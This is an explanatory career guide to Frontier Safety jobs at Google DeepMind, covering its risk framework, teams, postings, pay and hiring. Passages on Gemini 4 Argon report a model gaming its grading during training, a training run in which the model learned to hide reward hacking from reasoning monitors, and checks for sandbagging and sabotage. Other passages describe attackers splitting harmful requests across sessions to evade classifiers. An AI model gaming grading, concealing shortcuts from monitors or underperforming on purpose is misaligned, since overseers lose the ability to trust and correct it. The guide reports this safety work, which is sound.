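# Frontier Safety roles at Google DeepMind as a safety career path

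## What is Frontier Safety at Google DeepMind, and where does it sit in the company?

Google DeepMind (GDM) is Google's main AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Frontier Safety is GDM's name for measuring and managing severe risks from its most capable current and next-generation models. Engineers and scientists in these jobs try to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a damaging cyber attack, and whether it could undermine its developers' control over it. They also build safeguards and check whether they are sufficient.

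The jobs exist because of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), or FSF, a company policy that sets out which dangerous abilities Google looks for, how it tests for them, and what has to happen before it releases a model that has them. Someone has to design those tests, run them on each new Gemini, and write the argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. The policy is only 20 pages long and leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who do that work. Google acknowledges in the policy that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

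### Four editions in two years

Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of models at the time. The framework introduced capability thresholds in four domains. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists these as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D).

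Version 2.0 (4 February 2025) added recommended security levels for the thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025) and a section on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call GDM the first company to put misalignment into such a framework, though they are describing their own team's work. Version 3.0 (22 September 2025) added harmful manipulation as a risk domain. It also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) added a lower tier of thresholds for less severe harm and raised the recommended security for the misuse thresholds.

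Google announced that last edition by adding a short note to the September 2025 announcement. It was still the newest edition on GDM's list on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company also assesses the model against both tiers of threshold.

### Critical and tracked capability levels

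A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model, without safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities the model would need for each.

For example, a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, called "CBRN uplift level 1", if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. The comparison is with a world that has no generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if a competitor's model is already just as helpful.

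Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower than CCLs and cover risks that are significant but not severe. The CBRN TCL concerns the same people and the same sort of scenario as the CBRN CCL, and differs only in the scale of the harm. Google gives no figure for where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. Each CCL also has an alert threshold just below it, because a model that crosses that threshold may have successors that reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

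Google defines five CCLs and two TCLs across four risk domains. The security levels in the last column follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers anyone would need to run a stolen copy. Google added "2+" to that scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

| Domain | Threshold | A model reaches it if it... | Recommended security |
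|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | TCL | helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | no fixed level |
| CBRN | CCL: uplift level 1 | helps the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | CCL: uplift level 1 | helps enough with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | CCL: level 1 (exploratory) | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
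| ML R&D and misalignment | TCL: stealth and situational awareness | understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | no fixed level |
| ML R&D and misalignment | CCL: acceleration level 1 | has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D and misalignment | CCL: automation level 1 | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

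The CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds cover misuse, meaning people using a model to do harm. The ML R&D and misalignment domain combines two worries, that a model might pursue goals nobody gave it and that it might speed up AI research faster than society can adapt. Google asks for its strongest security in this domain, reasoning that someone who stole such a model could use it to build far more powerful ones. Autonomy, one of the original four domains, is no longer listed.

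### The five stages of the risk process

Google runs its models through five stages: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance.

Identification is the desk work of finding ways a model could cause serious harm and turning them into specific scenarios, which are then used to set the thresholds. The inherent risk assessment then measures what a given model could contribute to those scenarios with no safeguards in place. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model. For later versions, it does a lighter check after each completed post-training run (the later phase of training, which shapes how a model behaves) and repeats the full assessment only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It may also skip the full assessment for a small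 release to trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the risk.

At this stage, Google mainly uses "early warning evaluations", which are tests of dangerous abilities built around its scenarios. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, because a weak test would understate what a determined outsider could get the model to do. For AI research, Google can also look at its own records of how much its models have sped up its researchers, because it doubts that any outside group would try much harder than Google to automate this work.

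Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft or tampering. Deployment mitigations apply to the model in use and include safety training, monitoring, detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards), and acting against abusive accounts. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan. The plan usually centres on mitigations, but if the model still looks far from the CCL, the plan may be to move the alert threshold instead.

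Staff then assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps. They attack their own safeguards to see how well they hold, and estimate how likely misuse is and how bad it would be. If the model has reached a CCL, they must also write a safety case, which is a documented argument with evidence that the risk has come down to an acceptable level.

Reviewers then decide whether to accept the risk. A model that has reached no threshold passes by default. If a model has reached a misuse threshold, reviewers may consider what other companies' public models can already do and how well those models are protected. A competitor's poorly guarded model can therefore count in favour of releasing Gemini, though it doesn't affect whether Gemini has reached the threshold. For misuse, the review of deployment safeguards covers only releases outside Google. For ML R&D and misalignment,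 it also covers high-risk internal uses, such as having the model do part of Google's own AI research, because a model that works against its developers can do harm without being released.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much work this involves. It has separate threat models and threshold assessments for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, a chapter on misuse safeguards, and a long chapter on loss of control that covers both misalignment and AI research. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, but some parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved.

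### From one team to many

A small group did much of this when the framework first appeared. GDM has had a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2016, and by 2024 it had become the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT). ASAT's work then had two themes, AGI Alignment, which covered research on making future systems pursue the goals people intend, and Frontier Safety, which covered the framework and the tests for dangerous abilities. ASAT described its work the same way when recruiting in early 2025. It was part of a larger AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, which also included Gemini Safety, the team that does safety training for the current Gemini models.

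By July 2026, Frontier Safety had expanded beyond that arrangement. Shah and Farquhar describe it as "spread across a huge number of teams across Google" and list it as only one of seven areas of ASAT's work. The framework's wording has also broadened, from "Google DeepMind" in earlier versions to "Google" in version 3.1.

So "Frontier Safety" in a job title doesn't settle which team the job belongs to. The postings give the best outside view, and they point to two homes:

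- **Risk Assessment**, which measures what models can do and whether mitigations suffice, was part of ASAT in Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment*, a posting from December 2025.
- **Loss of Control**, which builds monitoring and controls for AI systems that might be misaligned, was also in ASAT, according to Google's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), from April.
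- **Mitigations**, which defends against misuse, sat in Gemini Safety in Google's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), also from April.
- **Risk Modelling and Governance**, which develops and updates the framework, had no parent team in Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Framework Risk Modelling and Governance*, from August 2026.

This split fits Shah and Farquhar's description of ASAT, which they say conducts risk assessments with many partner teams and contributes to mitigations "less centrally". But the evidence for the split is getting old. Google's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026), from June, and *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026), from July, don't name the parent team. This is probably due to a change of template, since both ads open with stock text about working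 at Google instead of the team's own description. ASAT was also still advertising sub-teams that build controls for GDM's internal agents in July, in Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*. However, the ads don't rule out a transfer between teams.

### Leaders, numbers and what outsiders cannot see

*We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) confirms that Rohin Shah leads ASAT. In 2024 and early 2025, the team named Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as its wider leadership, with GDM's co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. The most recent sign of who speaks for Gemini's safety is the byline of *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 13 October 2026), but it doesn't show whether Dragan still heads the whole of the 2024 structure.

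The last public estimate of ASAT's size is from 2024, when the team put it at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on robustness to attack. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so the estimate is probably well out of date, but Farquhar and Shah don't give a newer one.

A figure of about 90 did circulate in August 2026, but it seems to describe a different group. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move its AI responsibility team of roughly that size out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, described the same 90 people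 as assessing Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which is Frontier Safety's subject matter. Some of the "huge number of teams" may therefore now sit outside DeepMind, but it isn't clear which ones, or whether any of the jobs above moved with them.

Outsiders also cannot see who makes the final decision. Throughout the framework, the power to accept a risk belongs to "the appropriate governance function", and the one-paragraph section on governance names no committee or officer. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that readers cannot learn from the framework who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Someone who joins Risk Assessment will write findings for this governance function, with no public way of knowing beforehand who sits on it.

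## What do people in these roles do, and how does it differ from alignment research?

Most public evidence about the daily work of Risk Assessment, Mitigations, Loss of Control, and Risk Modelling and Governance comes from Google's job postings, which describe what the company wants from a new hire and may not match how that person spends the week.

### The four jobs

Risk Assessment staff try to find out what a model can do and tends to do, early enough for someone to build safeguards. They look for new ways a model could cause severe harm, design tests for them and forecast risks that haven't appeared yet. They measure risk before and after mitigation, since a safeguard that works against known risks may fail in a new setting. Google DeepMind warned applicants in December 2025 that this research often has no achievable "right answer". Part of the difficulty is knowing whether a test works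 when it has to detect dangers before any real-world examples exist.

The team can't test everything, so its engineers also have to pick the measurements most likely to change a decision. ASAT and the research group Epoch AI developed a single score for a model's overall abilities, and Shah and Farquhar say it can help them work out which models most need assessing. The duties in Google's July 2026 posting are much the same as in the December one, though its examples of risk areas no longer include CBRN. Specialists elsewhere in Google might run those tests, or the change might not be significant.

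Mitigations engineers try to stop people from misusing Gemini. If someone wants help with a cyber attack, a classifier, which is a model trained to recognise harmful use, might catch a blunt request. A more careful attacker would split the job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over many sessions. In April 2026, Google therefore wanted engineers who could build classifiers and also combine weak signals from separate sessions. They would build semi-automated systems that track persistent offenders and apply strikes to their accounts. They would also test their own defences with automated red-teaming, which uses software to search for ways past a safeguard.

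The team covers cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and CBRN weapons, plus conventional explosives, which aren't part of the framework's CBRN domain. Google wants the safeguards not to block legitimate uses. This limits what they can block in cyber security, where a defender looking for a flaw may ask the same questions as an attacker.

Loss of Control engineers prepare Google to use AI systems that might be misaligned within the company. They work out how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) could cause harm if it pursued goals nobody intended. They then build monitors for its reasoning and behaviour, and decide how Google should respond to an alarm without making the agent useless. They also try to foresee how their own controls could fail. Google wrote in its April 2026 posting that the team doesn't think this kind of control can replace alignment as AI becomes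 far more intelligent, but thinks it is important for as long as people can still monitor AI effectively.

The Risk Modelling and Governance job involves a lot of writing and management. Google's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a job leading a team of researchers. This person would write updates to the framework, help define its thresholds and model the severe harms that Google's systems might cause. They would also work with the evaluation and mitigation teams to judge whether safeguards are adequate, write the public safety reports, and "represent" risk assessment when Google prepares to launch a model. Google doesn't explain that last duty. It suggests that the person would take part in launch discussions, but the posting doesn't mention a vote or a veto.

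### Gemini 4 Argon, from assessment to release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A select group of cyber defenders got it first, through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers got it on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*).

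Google's postings don't link any of the four jobs to Argon. The matches in this table are inferences from the duties in the postings and the contents of Argon's safety report.

| Stage | What Google did for Argon | Closest job | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | described how the model could lead to harm in each risk domain | Risk Modelling and Governance | fairly well, though Risk Assessment staff also look for new risk pathways |
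| Capability tests | compared the model with the CCLs and TCLs | Risk Assessment | well, but partner teams probably supplied some tests |
| Misuse safeguards | trained the model for safety, added safeguards and enforced rules on accounts | Mitigations | very well, apart from the safety training, which other Gemini Safety staff may do |
| Control of the AI system | set up monitoring and prevention | Loss of Control | very well |
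| Alignment tests | looked for cheating, overreach and sabotage | probably ASAT's alignment researchers | moderately well, since Risk Assessment staff also study what models are inclined to do |
| Safety report and launch | published the findings and widened access in steps | Risk Modelling and Governance | well for the report, but the decision belongs to Google's governance function |

The rest of the work depends on the threat models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (2025), which covers an earlier model, shows how staff write them up. For CBRN, they started from scenarios that would meet the framework's threshold, so the tests have to measure whether the model can give the help those scenarios require.

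Google also used independent outside testers for Argon's CBRN assessment. It considered whether the model had recognised that it was being tested or had underperformed on purpose, because a model that hid its abilities could otherwise pass as safe. Some of the tests probably came from outside the Risk Assessment team. For Gemini 3 Pro, Shah and Farquhar credit partner teams with the research behind the cyber and manipulation tests, while ASAT supplied the tests of stealth and situational awareness.

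Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research takes more than a test score, so Google based its finding of no significant overall acceleration on what it calls a holistic assessment.

Google tested the misuse safeguards with coverage evaluations, which presumably check whether the safeguards catch the harmful uses they are meant to, and robustness tests, which examine how severe a jailbreak can get. Both addressed cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm. The chapter has no section on manipulation, even though Google assessed Argon's manipulation abilities at length. This may be because the manipulation threshold is still exploratory.

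The Fairwind Program is a different sort of safeguard that controls who gets the model. Kovacs reported that the program gave defenders Argon without its usual guardrails, and that Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The ability to find such vulnerabilities would be as valuable to attackers as to defenders.

Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. GDM's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* (May 2026) had described tests of this kind. Some put the model in simulated settings, and others were "honeypots" based on GDM's real code for alignment research that gave the model a chance to undermine the safeguards meant to oversee it. The lack of sabotage is some evidence that Argon isn't scheming, but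 Shah and Farquhar think honeypots are unlikely to catch a very competent schemer.

The safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also contains a finding that Loss of Control engineers would need to know if their monitors read a model's reasoning. Google looked back at a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. By the end, terms related to reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) were 61% less frequent. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions had risen by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. The pressure therefore seems to have taught the model to mention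 its shortcuts less often.

The framework makes an exception for small releases to trusted testers, so the defenders' early access doesn't by itself show that Google had finished assessing Argon by 30 September.

### The contrast with alignment research

Google DeepMind has divided this work by time horizon. In its December 2025 posting, Frontier Safety focused on the near future, while the rest of ASAT worked on keeping systems further ahead aligned and safe. That longer-term work included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

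ASAT's research on debate is a good example of the longer-term work. In debate, two AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can find the truth. A dishonest debater can spoil this by breaking an easy problem into many hard pieces, so that its opponent can't tell which piece contains the flaw. Shah and Farquhar describe a version in which the opponent gives probabilities for the claims instead of picking one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't, because its obfuscation hides the answer from it too. Google can release the next Gemini even if debate never works in practice, but it needs someone to finish the CBRN assessment before then.

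The two kinds of work have also differed in how people get their projects. In a February 2025 hiring post, Rohin Shah wrote that most ASAT members could choose their own projects if they persuaded Shah that the work could plausibly help and found enough collaborators. Frontier Safety had "somewhat more assignment of people to particular tasks".

Frontier Safety and alignment research don't divide neatly into people who follow orders and people who choose their own work. Shah guessed that their own views drove roughly half of the team's priorities, while calling the number completely made up. Shah also preferred doing fairly obvious work well to aiming for research breakthroughs, including in research on debate.

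### Alignment research moves into production

By July 2026 the division by time had become much weaker. Shah and Farquhar wrote that ASAT was "fully in the midgame" and was focusing more on getting its work into production. The clearest sign is Deep Alignment, a fairly new area in which ASAT looks for ways to make Gemini itself better aligned, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into use.

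ASAT had previously avoided this sort of project because Gemini's day-to-day priorities took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change. Current models are probably similar enough to those that could greatly accelerate AI research that progress on aligning them would carry over. Choices made now may also affect later systems. And if near-future Gemini models end up driving AI research themselves, those are the models that need to be aligned.

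Deep Alignment's published projects are close to ordinary model development. One looks at how the stages of post-training shape Gemini's safety, and another at why simple filtering of the training data fails to improve safety.

Gemini Safety, in turn, has moved towards alignment research. In the job advertisement *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind seeks someone to work with the AGI Safety team on developing training methods that make Gemini "deeply safe and aligned", especially when it acts as an agent. This description would almost fit Deep Alignment too.

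Among alignment researchers, those in interpretability do the work that overlaps most with Frontier Safety's, through probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Google DeepMind's 2025 advertisement for a new Applied Interpretability team already included a plan to help Frontier Safety build probes that could detect when someone was using a deployed model for cyber attacks. New hires on the team could expect to spend half their time on novel research and half on implementing existing methods, with much less autonomy than in a typical PhD.

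Much of the difficulty was engineering. Google runs Gemini on highly optimised code, and one of the team's leaders had already had to solve what the advertisement calls "gnarly infrastructure issues" to make the model's internal activity usable there. Shah and Farquhar say that by July 2026, interpretability researchers had helped implement GDM's production misuse mitigations. They add that the framework helped by prompting Google to start well before it needed the probes, which affect many parts of its systems. These researchers were therefore doing work that would fit the Mitigations posting, though their team was on the alignment side.

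In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah argued that implementing safety work inside a company had become the harder part. ASAT's general engineering role, which Google advertised again in August 2026, combines research on new alignment methods with putting control systems into production and making sure product teams adopt the research correctly.

ASAT hasn't entirely settled how much it can learn about future models from current ones. In their hiring post, also from July 2026, Farquhar and Shah say they expect much of the work on current systems not to generalise to the systems that pose significant risks. This is in tension with their case for Deep Alignment, though the two are compatible if Deep Alignment can pick the minority of projects that will generalise. It tries to do that, but nobody can check its picks until the later systems exist. Farquhar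 and Shah also concede that focusing on the future has probably made them late to some useful work on present models.

### The differences that remain

Misuse is still the clearest difference. A Mitigations engineer tries to stop people from using Gemini to obtain weapons or break into computer networks. That job would exist even if Gemini were perfectly aligned with its developers' intentions. Alignment researchers may contribute tools to this work, as they did with probes, but they mainly study what the AI system itself is trying to do.

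Risk Assessment staff also have to give Google a conclusion about a particular model, and an uncertain answer before release is more useful to the company than a better one afterwards. They could not have dropped the cyber assessment of Argon even if it had gone badly. An alignment researcher usually tries to produce a method or explanation that will hold for other models too, and can sometimes drop a project that isn't working. GDM's interpretability researchers dropped work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, after mostly negative results on practical tasks.

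The difference in freedom has probably shrunk. ASAT still prefers to hire excellent people and adapt the team to them, but Google DeepMind said in a July 2026 footnote that the team's ongoing responsibilities leave less room for this than before. There is no newer public statement on whether Frontier Safety staff still get more assigned tasks than their colleagues.

Time horizon now separates Frontier Safety from alignment research mainly in long-term work, such as research on debate, which aims at superhuman systems. That distinction was always hard to apply to Loss of Control, whose engineers build near-term monitors against a danger that alignment researchers have worried about for years. ASAT's general posting also offers control work, described in nearly the same terms, so two engineers could be doing much the same job even though only one has "Frontier Safety" in their title.

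## What do the postings ask for, and how does hiring work?

Most of the Frontier Safety jobs that Google advertised in 2026 are for people with several years of work experience. Some also require experience in a "frontier AI environment", which few people outside the big AI companies have. ASAT's own hiring post sounds more welcoming.

### The 2026 postings

"Foundation models" in this table are large general-purpose models such as Gemini.

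| Job | Posted in 2026 | Location | Minimum experience | Preferred background | US base pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigations engineer (UK) | 7 April, again on 18 June | London | 5 years in software; 3 years testing, maintaining or launching products | April: language models, safety evaluation. June: security detection, classifiers, red-teaming | not given |
| Loss of Control engineer | 19 April | San Francisco (the text adds London) | 5 years in engineering, including Python; work in a frontier AI environment; frontier model risk | AI tools for AI research, security detection, monitoring of AI reasoning | $174,000–252,000 |
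| Mitigations engineer (US) | 25 April | San Francisco or Mountain View | as in London, plus work in a frontier AI environment | as in London in June | $174,000–252,000 |
| Loss of Control scientist | 15 June | San Francisco | 2 years; otherwise as for the engineer | almost the same as for the engineer | $174,000–253,000 |
| Risk Assessment engineer | 4 July | San Francisco, London or New York | 5 years in deep learning or with foundation models; work on AI risks in production systems | PhD in computer science or machine learning, safety research, publications | $174,000–253,000 |
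| Risk Modelling and Governance scientist | by 27 August | London | PhD in economics, philosophy or a STEM subject, or equivalent experience; 3 years of research in frontier AI safety or governance | running complex projects, forecasting, explaining technical matters to policy experts | $207,000–300,000 |

The pay figures leave out bonuses and shares. The Risk Assessment job has a 15% bonus target, which would bring cash pay to between about $200,000 and $291,000. The governance job has a 20% target, which would bring cash pay to roughly $248,000 to $360,000. It probably pays more because whoever gets it will lead a team. Google lists the governance job for London but quotes only a US range, and neither London posting for Mitigations mentions pay, so British applicants would have to ask the recruiter.

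The years of experience may be easier to meet than the other minimums. For both Loss of Control jobs, Google wants people who have worked in frontier AI research and development and have experience of frontier model risk. It kept both requirements for the scientist even though it cut the required years from five to two. Time at a government testing institute or an independent evaluator might count, but the postings don't define either requirement. Google also asks the engineer for five years in "engineering and agentic assistance", which applicants can't take literally because hardly anyone was working with AI agents of this kind in 2021.

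The frontier requirement also depends on location. Google asks US applicants for Mitigations to have worked across the path from research to deployment in a frontier AI environment. It left that requirement out of the London posting in April and again in June, though the June posting listed the same duties almost word for word. A software engineer who has never worked at an AI company could therefore meet the stated minimum in London but not in San Francisco. Google doesn't explain the difference. It may have expected fewer applicants with frontier experience in London, or two recruiters may have filled in the form differently.

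### The skills behind the lists

The Risk Assessment and Loss of Control roles require Python, while Mitigations roles accept any programming language. Risk Assessment applicants must also have designed and run AI experiments. That experience matters because a low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model is harmless or that the test is broken, and someone who has never built such a test will struggle to tell which. In December 2025, Google DeepMind also wanted people who could quickly navigate unfamiliar code.

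Mitigations focuses more on software that has to keep working in public use. Google prefers people who have taken a safety defence from a research idea to a large production system. It also values experience with JAX, its machine learning library, and TPUs, its machine learning chips. Applicants can learn JAX at home, but experience running a safeguard for millions of users is harder to get.

Both Mitigations and Loss of Control favour people who have worked in cybersecurity detection and response. Security teams have to spot rare attacks amid normal activity without raising so many false alarms that their colleagues ignore them. Monitoring Gemini's users, or Gemini itself, is much the same problem, so people who have worked on fraud or spam at an ordinary technology company may be better prepared than they think.

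Good judgement is harder to show on questions where nobody can check the answer. For the governance job, Google asks for a record of applying "conceptual and quantitative reasoning methods" to uncertain research or forecasting problems. An example would be estimating how much a chatbot raises a terrorist group's chances of making a weapon, and saying which evidence would change the estimate.

Risk Assessment staff also have to explain their findings to technical colleagues. The governance scientist has a wider audience of senior managers, governance bodies and policy experts, and also writes Google's external safety reports. Since other people make the launch decision, a good evaluation may do little to reduce risk if its readers misunderstand it.

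In December 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that success in Risk Assessment would depend mostly on a person's general ability to assess and manage future risks, and less on specialist knowledge. It thought the most useful specialist knowledge would probably be of AI research and loss of control. It described everyone on the team as "members of technical staff" and expected them to be strong in both research and engineering, whatever their job title.

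Google dropped the remark about general ability from the July 2026 posting. It also asked for five years of experience in deep learning or with foundation models, instead of "extensive research experience" such as a PhD. The bottom of the pay range rose from $136,000 to $174,000, while the top rose only from $245,000 to $253,000. Google may now want more senior people for this team, or it may just have moved the job onto its standard form, which counts experience in years.

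### Weapons specialists

Google hires people for their specialist knowledge, but the clearest examples are in the Responsible Development and Innovation team. Google DeepMind's *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)*, a posting online in April 2026, offered a one-year job in Mountain View at $166,000 to $244,000. Applicants needed a PhD in synthetic organic chemistry, at least two years of postdoctoral or equivalent experience, thorough knowledge of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and first-author publications. People from national security could offer classified reports instead of publications.

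The chemist would test whether models can help someone obtain ingredients for chemical weapons, make the weapons and use them. Google DeepMind says the chemist would brief executives and directly influence "Go/No-Go" release decisions. It doesn't promise influence so directly in any of the Frontier Safety postings, although the governance scientist also takes part in launches.

In July 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a full-time job at Google DeepMind in London leading threat modelling for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A nuclear job followed in October. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google's listing asked for a PhD in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent practical experience. Applicants also needed to have worked with a US government laboratory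 and to know policy areas such as arms control or nonproliferation. The pay was $174,000 to $252,000 plus a 15% bonus.

The nuclear job is unusual because the specialist has to assess whether a model could help with nuclear weapons, but can't use classified or export-controlled information to do so. Google's listing, as Wilkins quotes it, therefore favours people who can develop "dual use science proxies for weapons topics". This presumably means testing the model on openly available science that is close enough to weapons work to show whether the model could help with that work.

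Biologists, chemists and physicists who want to work on the framework's CBRN thresholds should therefore look beyond job titles containing "Frontier Safety".

### How ASAT hires

Farquhar and Shah set out ASAT's process in July 2026:

1. **Application.** Candidates apply through a US or a UK form. ASAT strongly encourages them to upload a note in the cover letter field, with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want the job.
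2. **CV screen.** Staff read the CV together with the note.
3. **Screening interview.** This is a short quiz on a few things that matter to the team. It has no "leetcode", the stock programming puzzles that candidates for software jobs often spend months practising.
4. **"Remote onsite".** A fairly small number of candidates go on to about four interviews on a range of topics.
5. **Team matching.** A very small number have a last set of interviews to find the right team.

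The whole process usually takes at least a couple of months, though ASAT is trying to shorten it.

The note probably deserves more effort than most cover letters. Farquhar and Shah promise that a real person will read it, and they ask for "simple blunt language"; bullet points are fine. They want people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and they find this hard to judge from a CV. Candidates whose past jobs have nothing to do with extreme AI risk therefore need to explain why they want to change direction. They don't have to agree with the team on the details, since the team itself disagrees about the best plan. ASAT also looks for self-starters who can make decisions under uncertainty and who put the team's needs first.

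Candidates can use coding agents without limit in every engineering interview. Farquhar and Shah expect that most who choose not to will fail, because the team mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong agents. Useful preparation therefore includes giving an agent a large task and catching its mistakes.

A successful applicant won't necessarily end up in Frontier Safety. ASAT was hiring across all its areas, not just Frontier Safety, and placement is decided in the last round. Anyone who would accept only a Frontier Safety job should probably say so in the note.

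This is also ASAT's process, and other teams may hire differently. It is a reasonable guide to Risk Assessment and Loss of Control if those teams are still part of ASAT, but Google's June posting for London still listed Mitigations under Gemini Safety. Google doesn't describe the interviews in any Mitigations posting, so applicants for that team should ask the recruiter about coding agents and be prepared for programming puzzles.

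### Do applicants need a long record?

Farquhar and Shah write that applicants "don't necessarily need to be an experienced researcher", because some roles depend more on engineering skill. This is mostly compatible with postings that ask for five years of experience, since ASAT is relaxed about research experience in particular. For example, someone with five years in software and no publications has the background that Google asked for in its April posting for Mitigations in London. ASAT still expects its researchers to be fairly skilled engineers.

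ASAT's general posting also had lower minimum requirements than the Frontier Safety ones. In July 2026, Google asked for three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience working with research teams. It preferred safety research experience but didn't require it. For someone with three or four years of experience, this was an easier way in than the Risk Assessment job Google advertised that month.

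Some of the conflict is real, though. The Loss of Control postings list experience in frontier model risk as a minimum, and being a good engineer doesn't by itself provide that. In these postings, "equivalent practical experience" can replace a degree but doesn't reduce the years required. How strictly Google applies its minimums is unknown. ASAT's staff may be willing to overlook a missing year for someone with an excellent note, but a recruiter could reject the application before they see it.

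### What three kinds of applicant could do next

These suggestions are inferences from the postings and from ASAT's hiring post. They are not advice from Google.

A **software engineer** with five years of experience, including three on live products, fits Mitigations best, especially in London. Work on fraud, spam, account abuse or intrusion detection should go at the top of the CV, with numbers for what the system caught and missed. An engineer without such work could try a small version of the job, such as building a monitor that reads a coding agent's actions and flags dangerous ones. The useful part is then measuring its false alarms, trying to get past it and writing up honestly what got through. The project would also give the engineer something concrete to write about in ASAT's two paragraphs. Doing a PhD for this route looks like a poor use of time, since Google lists the degree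 only as a preference.

For a **machine learning PhD student**, Risk Assessment is the natural target, but it requires at least five years of experience. Google doesn't say whether doctoral years count. They might, since the posting asks for experience "in deep learning" without specifying paid work, so it would help if the dates on the CV made the total easy to see. The requirement to have dealt with AI risks in production systems is harder to meet from a university. An internship at an AI company or time at a testing institute would help with that, and perhaps with the two-year Loss of Control scientist job.

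In the meantime, the student could design a test for one dangerous ability and measure how much the result changes when the model gets better tools or more attempts. This is close to what Risk Assessment staff do, and it could become a publication. Someone at GDM may also be able to help. Farquhar and Shah say that ASAT encourages members who value outside research to advise on it, partly because many of the team's ideas don't need a company's resources. They don't want individual emails, so a mentoring programme would be a better way to find an adviser.

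A **policy researcher** has fewer roles to choose from. The governance job doesn't list Python and is open to economists and philosophers, but it is a leadership position and requires three years of research in frontier AI safety or governance. Google's examples are work on safety frameworks, threat models and evaluations, so general experience in technology policy probably isn't enough. Someone new to the field would do better to spend those years doing such work at a research institute or a government body.

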